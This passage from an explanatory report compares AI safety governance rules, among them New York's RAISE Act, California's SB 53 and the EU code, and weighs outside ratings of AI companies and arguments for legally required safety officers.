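New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In early December 2026, developers did not yet have to comply with it.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its clause on internal governance is almost the same as California's, except that developers must describe their practices "in detail". A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change, so if the framework included a safety officer, the developer couldn't remove the post without the public noticing.

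A developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A large developer would probably worry more about the embarrassment of losing such a case than about the penalty.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that large developers will pay for the office through a charge that California doesn't have. The law therefore gives the outside regulator its own funding, but not the overseers inside the companies.

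Every two years, a large developer must send the office a statement naming its main owners and three people who can answer the office's questions, but it doesn't have to name a safety officer. The office may add reporting requirements, so it could ask who holds that job, whom they report to and how many staff they have. The department that houses the office already makes banks and insurers appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board, so it has experience with such rules. But the office's power to require more reporting probably would not let it require a new post.

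Lawmakers in both states considered requiring outside audits but dropped the requirement before the bills became law. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, and the RAISE Act, as introduced, also required outside auditors.

What remains could still face a federal challenge. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Mondaq.

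### The rules side by side

| Rule | Seniority | Independence | Resources | Force over an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel principles | The CRO reports to the board and can meet it without executives | The board controls appointment, dismissal and pay; no second executive job | The board or its risk committee approves the budget | None, because they apply to banks |
| Justice Department guidance | Prosecutors compare rank, pay and access | Prosecutors ask about private meetings with directors | Prosecutors ask about refused requests | Only in a criminal investigation |
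| EU code | A top executive monitors risk | That executive can't run research or products | "Appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| SB 53 | Not specified | Protection for whistleblowers | Not specified | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of the three AI rules requires a protected budget. The EU code comes closest to requiring an independent officer and a board committee, but companies can comply with the AI Act without either. The two state laws let each company design its own oversight, but require it to publish a description and follow it. The conditions that two attorneys general placed on OpenAI are much more specific, but they apply only to OpenAI.

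### What experts recommended in 2023

Experts supported stronger oversight structures before most of the present ones existed. In May 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey of experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 experts they contacted, 51 responded. Anthropic created its Responsible Scaling Officer post later that year.

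Respondents rated 50 statements about what the companies should do and, on average, agreed with all of them. Three of the statements called for a chief risk officer, a board risk committee, and an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Support was highest for particular checks on models. For example, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and have outsiders audit their models.

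The survey is good evidence that these structures were already a mainstream idea among people who worked on AI safety and governance, but much weaker evidence that they work. Respondents could agree with 50 recommendations without having to choose between, for example, a risk committee and twenty more testers. The 41 experts who didn't reply may also have been less enthusiastic. If all of them had disagreed with the most popular ideas, support would have been about 54% instead of 98%.

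### Ratings by outside groups

Outside groups now grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers six areas, including governance and accountability, which covers a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received an overall grade of C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies were in the D range. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but a panel of outside experts decides the grades.

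SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compares companies' risk management with good practice in other industries, and governance is one of its four categories. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic an overall score of 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It rated none of them better than "weak".

SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but Meta scored clearly below it in the index. The two ratings measured different things at different times, so both could be right. A board that wanted to look good could probably find a favorable rating to quote.

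Both ratings rely heavily on documents. SaferAI looks mainly at the safety frameworks that companies publish, and the index uses public information and companies' survey answers. This is a sensible start and rewards openness, but a rater reading documents in 2025 couldn't have known about the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had formally requested. A company could also earn credit for a committee that is impressive as described but never meets.

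The scores are also too old to reflect the companies' current arrangements. They came before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, before Google DeepMind changed its leadership, and before evaluators moved into Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices. Those evaluators could eventually give raters better evidence than documents, if the companies let them publish what they see.

### Should the law require a safety officer?

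Fan and Nguyen want the law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee, and there are good arguments for requiring more. A company can weaken a voluntary overseer just when a dispute begins. Competition also discourages any company from giving its safety officer more power than its rivals do, which is why Bouvard and Lee's model supports mandatory standards. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and questions whether rules centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk.

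Opponents of a law requiring AI companies to appoint safety officers can point to NASA's safety office after the Challenger accident and HBOS's risk committees, both of which worked less well in practice than on paper. Some of the officers appointed under such a law might have no influence.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was objecting to the bill as a whole, but a rule that an officer must be "suitably independent" would be open to the same criticism. Precise rules would avoid this criticism, but they date quickly, and a legislature could never revise them as often as Anthropic has revised its own scaling policy.

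Supporters of disclosure can argue that nobody yet knows which structure is best. If Anthropic relies on a trust, OpenAI on a charity's committee and Google on internal councils, outsiders can compare them, but a law imposing one design would end that comparison. The argument is reasonable as long as the companies disclose enough to compare. At present they don't publish the budgets of their safety functions or the number of launches those functions have delayed.

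Others would put the power to decide outside the company, where a chief executive can't fire whoever holds it. Amodei's proposed legislation, for example, would let the government block risky training. But an outside regulator depends on the company for information even more than a director does. It may also see a weakness without getting the company to fix it, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did. The two approaches help each other, because a regulator would find it easier to get the truth from a company with a strong safety officer.

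The danger of paperwork is real, but it isn't enough to defeat the case for a mandate. In the earlier illustrative example, an insider stopped 24% of dangerous decisions, and job protection raised this to 38%. Suppose a law requires that protection and half of the companies provide it only on paper. If nothing changes at those companies, the average still rises, to

(38% + 24%) / 2 = 31%

The gain disappears only if the companies that comply just on paper come to stop about 10% of dangerous decisions, down from 24%. That could happen if directors and regulators saw the officer's title and stopped asking questions. So opponents need to show that an empty title does harm, and the HBOS case suggests that it sometimes can.

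Some requirements are also much harder to fake than others. A company can give anyone the title of chief risk officer, but a regulator could quickly check, without knowing anything about AI, whether the company announced the officer's removal and whether the board approved the officer's budget.
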